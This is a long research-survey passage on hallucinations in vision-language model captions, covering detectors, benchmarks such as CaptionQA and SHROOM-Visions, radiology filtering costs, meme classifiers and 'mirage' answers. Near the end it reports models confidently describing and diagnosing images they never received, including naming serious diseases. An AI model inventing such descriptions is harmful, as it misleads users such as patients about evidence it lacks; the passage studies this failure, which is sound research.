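Other detectors use signals from inside the captioning model. The simplest is the probability the model gave to each word. If it wrote "red" with a probability of only 30%, the colour is worth checking. Some methods measure how much attention the model paid to the image when it wrote a word. Others train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts whether a word is wrong. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), for example, trained probes on a mixture of all the layers of two Qwen3-VL models. Reading these signals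 takes little extra computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which the developers of proprietary models rarely give.

Sampling needs no such access. The user asks the model the same question several times, with a setting that makes its answers vary, and measures how much they disagree. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, collected 15 answers to each question. The same model then grouped the answers by meaning, putting two together only if each implied the other, so that "navy" and "dark blue" could count as one answer. If $P_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the discrete semantic entropy (DSE) is

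$$\text{DSE}=-\sum_i P_i\log_{10}P_i$$

Suppose the question is "What colour is the mug?" and the model answers "blue" nine times, "red" three times and "green" three times. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

$$\text{DSE}=-(0.6\log_{10}0.6+2\times0.2\log_{10}0.2)\approx0.41$$

Fifteen different answers would give the maximum entropy, about 1.18. A filter that rejects everything above 0.3 would reject this question. But if the model answered "red" all 15 times, the entropy would be zero and the wrong answer would pass, because the method measures only consistency.

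### Scoring captions sentence by sentence

Saito and colleagues report their results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the percentage chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three correct sentences score 90, 80 and 70 and two wrong ones score 85 and 40, the correct sentence scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50, and a perfect detector gets 100.

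The table shows some of their detectors on captions by five of the eight models in the main comparison. The average covers all eight.

| Detector | ShareGPT's captions | Llama-4's | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini-3-Pro's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 |
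| Llama-4 (400B) | 81.1 | 64.7 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| BLIP | 53.5 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 52.6 |

Gemini-3-Pro was the best detector, with an average score of 79.8, while BLIP, an older and much smaller image-text model, was barely better than guessing. Scores tended to fall as the captioning models got stronger, because a strong model gets the easy things right and its remaining errors are subtle. No detector scored above 62.2 on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. Detectors also favour their own text, so using the same model to write and to check is a poor idea. GPT-4o, for example, gave its own wrong sentences higher scores than Llama-4's wrong sentences.

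When errors are rare, a checker with an AUROC in the seventies can produce mostly false alarms. Gemini-3-Pro has an AUROC of 75.8 when checking GPT-5, which gets about 65 of every 1,000 sentences wrong. If the scores of correct and wrong sentences follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches half of those 65 would also flag about 150 correct sentences, so more than four in five flags would be false alarms. That may be acceptable to someone who can discard most of the text, as when filtering training data, but it is a lot to ask of a person who has to look into every flag.

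The detectors tended to mark sentences near the start of a response as correct, whether or not they were. They received each sentence alone, without its position, so the wording must have caused this. Opening sentences are usually general, and models may rate general sentences as more plausible. Saito and colleagues also paired captions with random images and measured how likely each sentence was according to Llama-4. The wrong sentences were more likely than the correct ones, which suggests that many errors are things one would expect to read.

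Wrong directions and wrong counts were especially hard to catch. Averaging the scores of two detectors usually helped, but GPT-5-mini combined with a smaller Llama-4 still reached only 57.9 on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. These detectors date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better, though the captions they check will have improved too.

### Marking the wrong words

When a checker flags a whole sentence, the reader still has to work out which part is wrong. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which 27 teams tried to mark the exact words that were wrong. The material came from SHEEP, the four-language collection of annotated answers from Mickus and colleagues. It includes 1,600 deliberately false answers, intended to keep the test useful when today's models are gone. Writers looked at pictures and questions and wrote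 400 of these answers, each with one type of error, such as a wrong count. The researchers then had each answer translated into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand.

A system had to give the probability that each character of an answer belonged to a hallucination. The organisers compared these probabilities with the annotators' marks in two main ways. Character-level correlation is 1 if the probabilities rank the characters in the same order as the annotators' marks, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Overlap is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark "red" and the system marks "red mug", the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

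The best scores in each language averaged 0.58 for correlation and 0.51 for overlap. Perfect scores are not possible because the annotators disagreed about where errors begin and end. A system that marks nothing still scores 0.16 in English and about 0.26 in Chinese, because an empty response gets a perfect score whenever the annotators found no error. The systems left too many answers unmarked, 31 to 46% depending on the language, compared with 16 to 26% for the annotators.

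The ranking of the teams is also uncertain. TÜRKSAT came first in English, but when the organisers repeatedly resampled the test answers, its place on the measure that also required the right error type varied from first to tenth.

One entry, L1cache, did not use the images. On randomly selected English answers written by models, it reached a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.49 for TÜRKSAT and 0.30 for marking nothing. On the human-written answers, it reached only 0.30, compared with 0.65 for TÜRKSAT. Models' errors apparently follow patterns that a program can partly learn from text alone, such as where in an answer they tend to occur. These patterns may help in guessing which passages are risky, but they can't be used to determine what the picture shows.

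### Planted errors are easier to find

TÜRKSAT's correlation was higher on the human-written English errors (0.65) than on randomly selected model answers (0.49), and the other leading teams had the same gap. HalDec-Bench reports a similar difference for GPT-5-mini, which scored 94.6 on FOIL, an older test in which a program swaps a word in a correct caption, and 69.7 on GPT-4o's real errors.

Wang and colleagues tried to make planted errors harder to detect. They first had Gemini-3-Pro write captions for 1,000 images, including screenshots, charts and film posters. The captions averaged over 200 words. Annotators corrected the mistakes, and the differences between the two versions showed where the real errors were. The annotators found at least one error in 26% of the captions for nature photographs and in 90% of those for posters.

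Gemini-3-Flash planted errors by changing details in the corrected captions. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to look for the changes in each caption without the image. They removed every change it found and gave Gemini-3-Flash an explanation of what had revealed it, so that the next attempt would be subtler. After two rounds, the remaining errors were ones GPT-5.2 had failed to find from the text.

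This filtering made the errors harder to find even for a model that could see the image. The researchers measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of marked words that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that were marked). After the filtering, GPT-5.2's F1 with the image fell from 0.63 to 0.43, and its recall fell from 0.75 to 0.53. The model had apparently been catching some errors by their odd wording.

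The real errors were harder still:

| Detector | F1 on planted errors | F1 on real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Gemini-3-Pro was at a disadvantage here because it was checking its own captions, but GPT-5.4 did no better. The captions also averaged fewer than two real errors each, which lowers precision but does not explain why Gemini-3-Pro's recall fell from 0.66 to 0.10. Recall more likely fell because the errors left in a strong model's captions are the ones a strong model classifies as correct. The detectors ranked similarly on both sets, so planted errors are useful for choosing a detector, but results on them greatly overstate how many real errors it will catch.

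Captions with planted errors can also be used to train detectors. In *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025) found that about 5,000 of these captions trained a detector roughly as well as 500 captions in which people had marked the errors. Their best detector still marked only 30.1% of the wrong passages exactly.

For consumers who see only the text, the filtering step in DetailVerifyBench is more worrying than the scores. GPT-5.2 is a capable reader, but it could not find the planted errors from the text alone. A language model that answers questions from captions has the same difficulty, as does a blind person with no other source, because "a red mug" is as plausible as "a blue mug". Wang and colleagues selected the planted errors for being undetectable from the text, so these errors don't show what share of natural errors are like this. Llama-4's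 preference for wrong sentences suggests that the share is large.

### Internal signals when conditions change

In tests on ordinary captions, detectors that use internal signals do well. To find out why, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven such methods on captions that six VLMs wrote for 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. They compared the methods with a rule that treats an object as more suspicious the later it appears in the caption, and uses neither the image nor the meaning of the text. The rule had an average AUROC of 79.7, compared with 81.3 for the best of the seven methods.

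Two methods were little more than complicated versions of the position rule. SVAR adds up the attention that a word pays to the image, and PAS, from Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, adds up the attention it pays to the caption so far. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, moving it closer to the start of the caption, both methods rated it less suspicious. To check that the lost content was not responsible, they instead replaced those sentences with filler unrelated to the image. In LLaVA-1.5 captions, position alone accounted for 93% of the change in SVAR's scores and 98% of the change in PAS's.

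The researchers also kept the captions but replaced the photographs with a blank grey image. A detector that uses the image should then fail. The methods based on word probabilities dropped to chance or below, but SVAR and PAS did nearly as well as before. Finally, they asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, as a user who wants small hazards mentioned first might well do. Hallucinations then came earlier in the captions, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance.

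However, combining all seven methods with word position raised AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 captions from 83 to 89, so some of the methods provide information that position doesn't.

Probes can also perform worse on unfamiliar material. According to *VIB-Probe* (2026), an ordinary probe's performance fell by 32.4% when it was trained on POPE's yes/no questions and tested on M-HalDetect, a set of longer image descriptions. The drop was smaller for the paper's own probe, which was designed to ignore quirks of the training data. Anyone who plans to use a detector should test it on the kinds of prompts and text it will handle.

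### What filtering costs in radiology

Wienholt and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 706 questions about medical images, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-4o answered 51.7% of the full set correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 54.8%. The researchers then discarded every question with an entropy above 0.3.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 76.3%, but only 334 questions were left, so the filter had discarded 53% of them. By these figures it removed about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones, and let 79 wrong answers through. For GPT-4.1 the filter discarded 29% of the questions, and accuracy rose to about 68%. (The abstract gives 63.8%, but the results for the two parts of the test, and the stated gain of 13.5 points, both work out at 68.3%.)

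Much of the gain came from dropping the hard questions. The filter kept GPT-4o's answers to 114 of the 125 questions that asked only what type of scan the image was. Another 125 questions asked what was abnormal in the image, which a doctor would care about most. The filter kept 11 of GPT-4o's answers to these, and four were right. It kept 31 of GPT-4.1's, but only three of those consistent answers were right, a lower success rate than without the filter.

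The procedure cost about $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing the answers with one another. It also suits short answers better than full reports, which contain many separate statements.

### Why these checks miss omissions

All of these detectors check only what the text states, and their benchmarks contain no labels for missing content. Removing the errors found by a perfect detector would reduce "a red mug beside two pans" to "a mug beside a pan". Caption precision would rise from 0.6 to 1, but recall would stay at 3/7, and the caption would still omit the lit hob.

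An imperfect detector can cause more omissions. If software deletes every flagged sentence, each false alarm removes a true one, and the GPT-5 example above had nearly five false alarms for every error caught. A developer could ask a second VLM what a caption has left out, but these benchmarks could not measure the quality of its answer.

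## Tests in which a caption replaces the image

Evaluators can count a caption's omissions by writing a list of questions about the image, which sets in advance what the caption should mention. If one question about the kitchen photograph is "Is the hob lit?" and a text-only model can't answer it from the caption, the caption has left out information needed to answer it. Another model can answer the same questions from the photograph, and the gap between the two results measures how much is lost by having only the caption.

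*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test like this, with 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions. The paper appeared at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in June 2026.

### How CaptionQA works

The images are ordinary photographs, documents such as tax forms and financial reports, product pages from online shops, and scenes of rooms and objects as a robot or a person wearing a camera might see them. For each kind, the researchers listed the information that a system using the captions might need, such as an object's colour or the units in a table. The four lists have 69 entries in total. GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini then wrote questions for the entries that applied to each image, and about 50 questions per image passed the checks that followed.

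Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, answered every question ten times without the image, and the researchers discarded the questions it got right noticeably more often than chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the remaining questions with the image. If both chose the listed answer, the question went straight into the test. People reviewed the others and fixed or dropped them. The researchers checked 50 of the final questions for each kind of image and found 95 to 100% of them correct.

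Twenty-four VLMs captioned the images without knowing the questions. The standard prompt was "Describe this image in detail". Qwen2.5-72B then answered every question from each model's captions. On all but the yes/no questions it had an extra option, "Cannot answer from the caption". With $K$ for the number of ordinary options, each answer earns

$$s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it is right}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\\ \frac{1}{K}+0.05 & \text{if it is "cannot answer"}\end{cases}$$

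With four options, "cannot answer" earns 0.30 points, slightly more than the 0.25 that a random guess earns on average. Suppose the reader gets ten four-option questions about the kitchen, answers six correctly and one wrongly, and chooses "cannot answer" for three. The score is (6 + 3 × 0.30)/10 = 0.69. If invented details in the caption had caused it to answer those three wrongly, the score would be 0.60. The rule penalizes a false statement more than an omission, which suits users who can look for the answer elsewhere.

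The score also overrates useless captions. With Mistral Small's captions of robot scenes, the reader answered only 6.3% of the questions correctly, but the captions scored 33.8% because the reader left nearly all the others unanswered. The figures below use accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, because it is easier to interpret.

### How much accuracy the captions cost

Seven of the models also answered the questions directly from the images. The table averages results across the four kinds of image, weighting each equally. Its image column is the sum of the caption accuracy and the loss that Yang and colleagues report.

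| Model | Right from image | Right from caption | Loss | Loss on photographs | Loss on documents | Loss on product pages | Loss on robot scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.9% | 88.7% | 9.2 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.7% | 87.0% | 10.7 | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL (30B) | 95.7% | 84.7% | 11.0 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| GLM-4.1V (9B) | 94.8% | 80.7% | 14.1 | 17.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 24.9 |
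| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 73.6% | 16.4 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5 (38B) | 95.3% | 74.6% | 20.7 | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 88.9% | 56.4% | 32.4 | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

The proprietary models lost 9.2 to 16.4 points and the open ones 11.0 to 32.4. Even with GPT-5, the best captioner tested, replacing the image with a caption eliminated about one in eleven right answers. The loss was largest for robot scenes with every model, and smallest for product pages with every model except Claude. On product pages, captions scored 85% on brand names and 82% on product titles, but 68% on fine print and 65% on specifications, according to the *CaptionQA* supplement. A shop that indexed its products by caption would probably do well on searches for a brand and less well on searches for a particular voltage.

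A model's ability to answer questions about an image is a poor guide to the quality of its captions. Claude and LLaVA-OneVision were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but accuracy was 17 points higher with Claude's captions than with LLaVA-OneVision's. (The paper's introduction gives the difference for this pair as up to 32 points, but that figure is for GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision, whose image results are nine points apart.) When a VLM answers a question, it can look for the details the question is about. When it writes a caption, it has to choose what to mention and may leave out a detail it can see.

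### Omissions and wrong answers

The "cannot answer" option makes it possible to estimate how much of the loss comes from omissions. The paper reports how often the reader chose it, but that percentage apparently leaves out the yes/no questions, which don't offer the option. With some short captions, the reported percentage and the accuracy add up to more than 100%. A better estimate uses the scoring rule. Score and accuracy differ only by the points for "cannot answer", which are 0.30 on a four-option question, and most of the questions have four options. So

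$$\text{share unanswered}\approx\frac{\text{score}-\text{accuracy}}{0.30}$$

For Claude's captions of robot scenes, this gives (67.3 − 57.1)/0.30, or about 34%. Any question that was neither answered correctly nor left unanswered must have been answered wrongly. The next table averages these estimates over the four kinds of image. Its last column assumes that every miss in the image test was a wrong answer.

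| Captioning model | Right from caption | Unanswered from caption | Wrong from caption | Wrong from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0% | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL (30B) | 84.7% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| GLM-4.1V (9B) | 80.7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| InternVL3.5 (38B) | 74.6% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 56.4% | 32% | 12% | 11% |

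Unanswered questions make up more than half of the loss for every model, and nearly all of it for Claude and LLaVA-OneVision. Omissions also account for most of the difference between good and bad captioners. The share of wrong answers is twice as high with LLaVA-OneVision's captions as with GPT-5's, while the share of unanswered questions is six times as high.

Some of the wrong answers must come from omissions too. The reader has to choose an answer to a yes/no question, and if the caption never mentions a street sign, "no" is the natural answer to "Is there a street sign?" The reader also guesses occasionally. When the researchers gave it no caption, it responded that it couldn't answer about 93% of the time. The 6% wrong-answer rate with GPT-5's captions is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the harm from false statements.

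That limit is low compared with the share of captions that contain an error. Saito and colleagues found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences. A 300-word caption has perhaps 15 sentences, so at that rate about six in ten captions of that length would contain at least one error if errors were independent. But each question depends on only a few of a caption's statements, so most questions don't depend on a false one.

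### Length and instructions

The researchers repeated the test with captions of different lengths. Captions averaged 21 words with a prompt for a "very short caption", 317 with the standard prompt, and 471 with a prompt for a "very long and detailed" caption. (The supplement gives these averages as 22, 356 and 510.) Averaged over models and question types, accuracy was 33.8 points higher with the standard captions than with the shortest ones, and the longest captions added less than half a point more.

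Two of the models in the average, Mistral Small and the largest InternVL3, wrote captions that were close to useless under every prompt. They lower the average, so the usual gain from the first step was larger. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 51 points, from 37.7% to 88.7%. By the same estimate as before, its very short captions left 54% of the questions unanswered and led to wrong answers on 8%. The long captions must have contained more false statements, because they contained more statements overall, but they led to fewer wrong answers.

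The yes/no questions probably explain this. On questions about whether an object is present, accuracy was 27 points higher with the longest captions than with the shortest, but "cannot answer" responses fell by only 5 points. The reader may have been answering "no" about objects that the short captions didn't mention. This seems likelier than Yang and colleagues' explanation, which is that longer captions correct errors. People or systems that treat an unmentioned object as absent, as the hob monitor does, will be wrong when a caption omits an object that is there.

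Another prompt told the captioning model what to include by listing the topics that the questions covered. It produced the longest captions, about 650 words, but accuracy was 10.8 points lower on average than with the long prompt. The models tended to touch on each topic without describing much. On documents, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%. The supplement suggests that such lists may push models to invent details, but GPT-5's wrong answers rose only from about 8% to 11%, while unanswered questions rose from about 3% to 23%.

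Captions may work better when the model is told which question they should help answer. For *BLUEX Revisited* (2025), GPT-4o described the pictures in Brazilian university entrance exams so that text-only models could take the exams. It wrote one set of captions from the picture alone and another with the exam question in view. The second set tended to be much shorter, apparently because the model kept to what the question was about. This only works if the question is known when the caption is written, and an archive that captions photographs today doesn't know what people will ask about them next year. In an exam, the captioning model might also work out the answer and put it in the caption.

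### Doubts about the size of the loss

GPT-5 helped to write CaptionQA's questions, and most were included because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the listed answer when shown the image. This selection partly explains their scores of nearly 98% with images, and it makes their scores appear to drop more when a caption replaces the image. The effect is probably no more than a few points, since Qwen3-VL neither wrote nor approved questions and still scored 95.7% with images. GPT-5's captions may also have had an advantage, because it presumably mentions the same things in a caption that it noticed when writing questions. That would make its drop look smaller, and the published figures can't separate the two effects.

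The comparison also changes which model answers, because each VLM answered from the image, while Qwen2.5-72B answered from all the VLMs' captions. When the researchers tried several models on the same captions, GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-72B, so part of the loss is due to Qwen2.5-72B rather than the captions. The researchers didn't use GPT-5 because it was about a hundred times slower.

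The questions are harder than those many real systems face. The researchers included difficult images and removed questions that a model could answer from general knowledge. Removing those questions was right for measuring captions, because the reader could have answered them without using the caption. But in everyday use, a reader can draw on general knowledge. If someone asks whether a kitchen has a sink and the caption doesn't mention one, "probably" is a good answer. The loss in everyday use may well be smaller than 9 points for a captioner as good as GPT-5, and newer models probably write better captions than those of 2025.

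The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the losses. Yang and colleagues tested random subsets of the images and found that a tenth of them gave almost the same ranking.

Caption results alone don't show how much is lost when a caption replaces the image. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a text-only reasoning model solved over 75% of a set of visual problems using captions written by the two larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and concludes that good captions can supply enough information for reasoning. But the loss would be small if the same model could solve 78% with the images, and large if it could solve 95%. Some of the mistakes may also have been reasoning errors that no caption could have prevented.

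### A judge that reads twelve-word captions

In some tasks, replacing the image with a caption loses almost nothing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 as a judge to sort thousands of responses from VLMs that had received a question with a blank or unrelated image. The judge decided whether each response treated the image as if it showed what the question asked about, or instead noticed the problem or described what was really there.

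The judge read the question, the response and a caption in place of the image. Qwen3-VL-32B wrote the caption, a single phrase of at most twelve words that named the kind of image and its main subject, under instructions to leave out medical findings and any text in the picture. Such captions would do very badly on CaptionQA.

To see whether this mattered, the researchers ran the same judge again with the images attached in place of the captions. It gave the same verdict on 97.9% of 12,000 responses. An earlier run on 1,500 responses had given 98.0%. Raw agreement can look high merely because one verdict is common, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

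$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge marked 31.6% of the responses as failures when it had the images and 32.2% when it had the captions. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those rates would agree on 0.316 × 0.322 + 0.684 × 0.678, or about 57% of the responses, so kappa is (0.979 − 0.566)/(1 − 0.566), or about 0.95.

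A third of the responses were about blank images, which are easy to caption correctly, and agreement on these was 99.8%. Agreement was 98.3% when the image came from a different field than the question, such as a document in place of a scan, and 95.5% when it was the right kind of image but the wrong one. If the question is about one chest X-ray and the model received another, a twelve-word caption may fit both equally well.

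For more than half of the images that weren't blank, the captioning model also received other questions about the same image, with their correct answers, as evidence of what the image showed. One of the researchers checked 300 captions by hand, and very few needed correcting. Captions that a model writes from the image alone might contain more errors, though a phrase that names only the main subject has few details to get wrong.

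The two runs could agree closely and still both be wrong. People labelled 420 of the responses, and the caption-reading judge's kappa with them was only 0.63 after weighting for how the sample was drawn. According to these labels, about 40% of the responses the judge marked as failures were not failures. The judge would have made most of the same mistakes with the images, so the captions were not the main cause.

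When a judge reaches different verdicts from a caption and from the image, the caption isn't necessarily at fault, because the verdict from the image can be the worse one. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), VLM judges labelled sentences as figurative or literal, first from the text alone and then with a picture that matched the sentence. If the label changes had been unrelated to what the pictures showed, about half would have been towards the pictured meaning. Only one judge exceeded half. For six judges, fewer than 40% of the changes were towards the pictured meaning, so those six would have done better without the image.

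### Classifiers that read interpretations of memes

Whether a meme is hateful usually depends on how its picture and words combine. Several research groups have had a VLM explain a meme in writing before a smaller model classifies it. In *Demystifying Hateful Content*, Hee and Lee (2025) checked the VLM's explanations for errors and measured how well a classifier performed with them.

Hee and Lee used two open VLMs from 2023, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl. Each model first captioned the meme. It then received its own caption and the words printed on the meme, and wrote three sentences about the meme's message and any prejudice in it. One network turned this interpretation into a vector, another did the same for the meme itself, and a final layer used both vectors to decide whether the meme was hateful. They also trained versions that received only the interpretation or only the meme. The table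 shows the accuracy of these versions on Facebook's set of artificial memes, a set about misogyny (MAMI) and a set about COVID-19 (HarMeme).

| Input to the classifier | Facebook | MAMI | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meme only | 70.3% | 71.7% | 81.6% |
| InstructBLIP interpretation only | 68.6% | 66.5% | 77.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl interpretation only | 68.2% | 70.2% | 78.8% |
| Meme and InstructBLIP interpretation | 71.5% | 72.4% | 82.7% |
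| Meme and mPLUG-Owl interpretation | 71.5% | 72.3% | 81.9% |

Replacing the meme with an interpretation lowered scores by 1.5 to 5.2 points. LLaVA-OneVision's captions lowered scores much more in CaptionQA, although LLaVA-OneVision is a newer model. The comparison between memes and interpretations is not exact, because different networks process them, and the one for memes had already been trained on hateful memes before the experiment. The interpretations had their own advantage, since the VLM received the meme's printed words and could repeat them.

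The interpretations were often poor. Three university students rated 150 of them, all for hateful memes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean rating for accuracy was 3.2, and 66 interpretations (44%) averaged 3 or less. The mean for clarity was higher, at 3.8, so some interpretations were clear but wrong. Hee and Lee found three recurring faults: the VLM misidentified things in the picture, took sarcasm or wordplay literally, or stopped before it had finished.

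One example shows how a classifier can get the right label from a mistaken interpretation. The meme showed a crowd with rainbow flags and called the people in it mentally ill. The VLM took this as a remark about mental illness in the community and missed the attack on the people in the picture. The classifier still labelled the meme hateful. An analysis found that the words "mentally" and "ill", which were also in the VLM's interpretation, had weighed heavily in the decision. Hee and Lee chose this example from memes that the combined classifier got right and a meme-only one got wrong, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

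Relying on individual words can also cause errors. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025) describes a supportive meme that was labelled "harmful". The paper suggests that the VLM focused on phrases such as "attacks on our community" and missed the positive message.

The students' ratings and the classifier's accuracy are about as close as these studies come to connecting errors in the text with errors in the decision, but Hee and Lee didn't compare them meme by meme. The errors in the text would be mostly harmless if the classifier did equally well on memes with accurate and inaccurate interpretations, but better interpretations would be worth the effort if its mistakes were concentrated among the 66 memes with poor ones. The ratings also covered only hateful memes, so they don't cover interpretations that wrongly describe a harmless joke as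 prejudiced, the errors that would matter most to the person whose post gets removed.

When a system improves after generated text is added, the text may not be the cause. *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (2025) reports 72.0% accuracy for a system that combines captions, answers to questions about the picture and a search for similar labelled examples. A classifier that used only the words on the meme reached 59.2%. But a version of the system that retrieved explanations instead of examples with detailed labels also reached 59.2%, so most of the gain probably came from the labels.

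### Fine detail and general meaning

GPT-5's very short captions, at around 21 words, led to correct answers on only 38% of the questions in CaptionQA. Yet Ahmed and colleagues' judge reached nearly the same verdicts from captions of at most twelve words as it did from the images. The main difference between the tests is that the judge's task required the general subject of the picture, while CaptionQA's questions are mostly about particular details.

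The same contrast appears within CaptionQA. Every model's captions let the reader answer whether a certain scene was indoors or outdoors, but none showed whether the canopy above a scooter was open or closed. With the standard prompt, captions of photographs scored 82% on average for questions about the overall scene and 63% for questions about where things were. In robot scenes, they scored about 83% on identifying the activity and 52% on planning how to handle an object. A robot relying only on a caption could often identify that someone is cooking but would lack details such as which way the pan's handle points.

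General facts survive better partly because a picture contains several clues to them. Suppose a caption mentions each thing in the kitchen photograph with a probability of 0.6. Whether the hob is lit depends on one clue, so the caption supplies it 60% of the time. Any of the mug, the pan and the hob might suggest that the room is a kitchen. If the caption includes or omits each of them independently, at least one appears with probability

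$$1-(1-0.6)^3\approx0.94$$

Real omissions aren't independent, because a caption that skips one small object on the worktop will probably skip the others, but the direction of the effect should be the same. False statements matter less for general facts for the same reason. If a caption gets the colour of a mug wrong, a reader can still tell from the rest of it that the room is a kitchen.

The captions for the judge and the interpretations of memes also had a known purpose. The captions only had to name the main subject, and the interpretations only had to explain the message. In CaptionQA, by contrast, the captioning model wrote each caption without access to the roughly 50 questions it would be used to answer.

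Access to the image also matters. In Hee and Lee's experiment, classifiers that received both the meme and its interpretation were 0.3 to 1.2 points more accurate than those given only the meme. Most of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the interpretations may not have helped much, but they did no visible harm despite their faults. Hee and Lee had kept the meme as an input partly to make the classifier less dependent on misleading text. Training probably helped too, since the classifier could learn from thousands of labelled examples how far to rely on the interpretations. A general-purpose VLM that receives an image and a faulty caption has usually had no such training.

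## Experiments that withhold the image or supply false text

Captioning models make more errors on hard pictures, and the people or systems that use the captions may find the same pictures hard. A wrong answer after a wrong caption therefore doesn't prove that the caption caused it.

Suppose a VLM answers questions about 100 captioned photographs and ignores the captions. It answers 90% of questions correctly for the 50 clear photographs, 2 of which have a wrong caption, and 50% for the 50 dim photographs, 20 of which have a wrong caption. Its accuracy is then 75% on photographs with a correct caption and 54% on those with a wrong one, only because most of the wrong captions are on dim photographs.

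An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the question the same and changing only the evidence. If the picture also stays the same and accuracy falls when an error is added to the text, the picture's difficulty can't explain the drop.

### Answers about missing or mismatched images

The simplest experiment withholds the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the model never received. Ahmed and colleagues, whose judge read captions in place of the images, extend the term to any case in which a model treats an absent or unrelated image as the evidence the question is about. When one model was given an all-black picture and asked where the colon was most prominent, it answered the upper right quadrant.

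OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that when the company removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, its older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time. GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had given GPT-5 impossible tasks during training, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The test closely resembles this training, so GPT-5's rate may be higher on less similar tasks.

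Asadi and colleagues found much higher rates. When asked about missing images in 20 categories, models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind common in model testing raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Some of the difference from OpenAI's result presumably comes from the questions, and some from the version of GPT-5, since OpenAI tested the one that reasons before answering.

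The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but more of its answers named a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph of a mole fails to upload, the reply may wrongly suggest cancer and give no sign that the photograph is missing.

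Accuracy scores can hide this failure because models can often infer the answer from the wording of the question. On six popular tests, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. A small text-only model trained on questions from a chest X-ray test outscored the leading VLMs and the average radiologist on new questions from the same test. CaptionQA's developers tried to avoid this problem by dropping questions that a model could answer without the image.

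A model can also ignore an image that it did receive, which is harder to detect. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image for indirect evidence of whether the image affected them.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tried to eliminate mirages in ten open VLMs through training. They first trained the connector to match each question with its correct image rather than wrong ones. They then trained the language model on each question with four images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and one from another field. The target response was a refusal for every image except the correct one.

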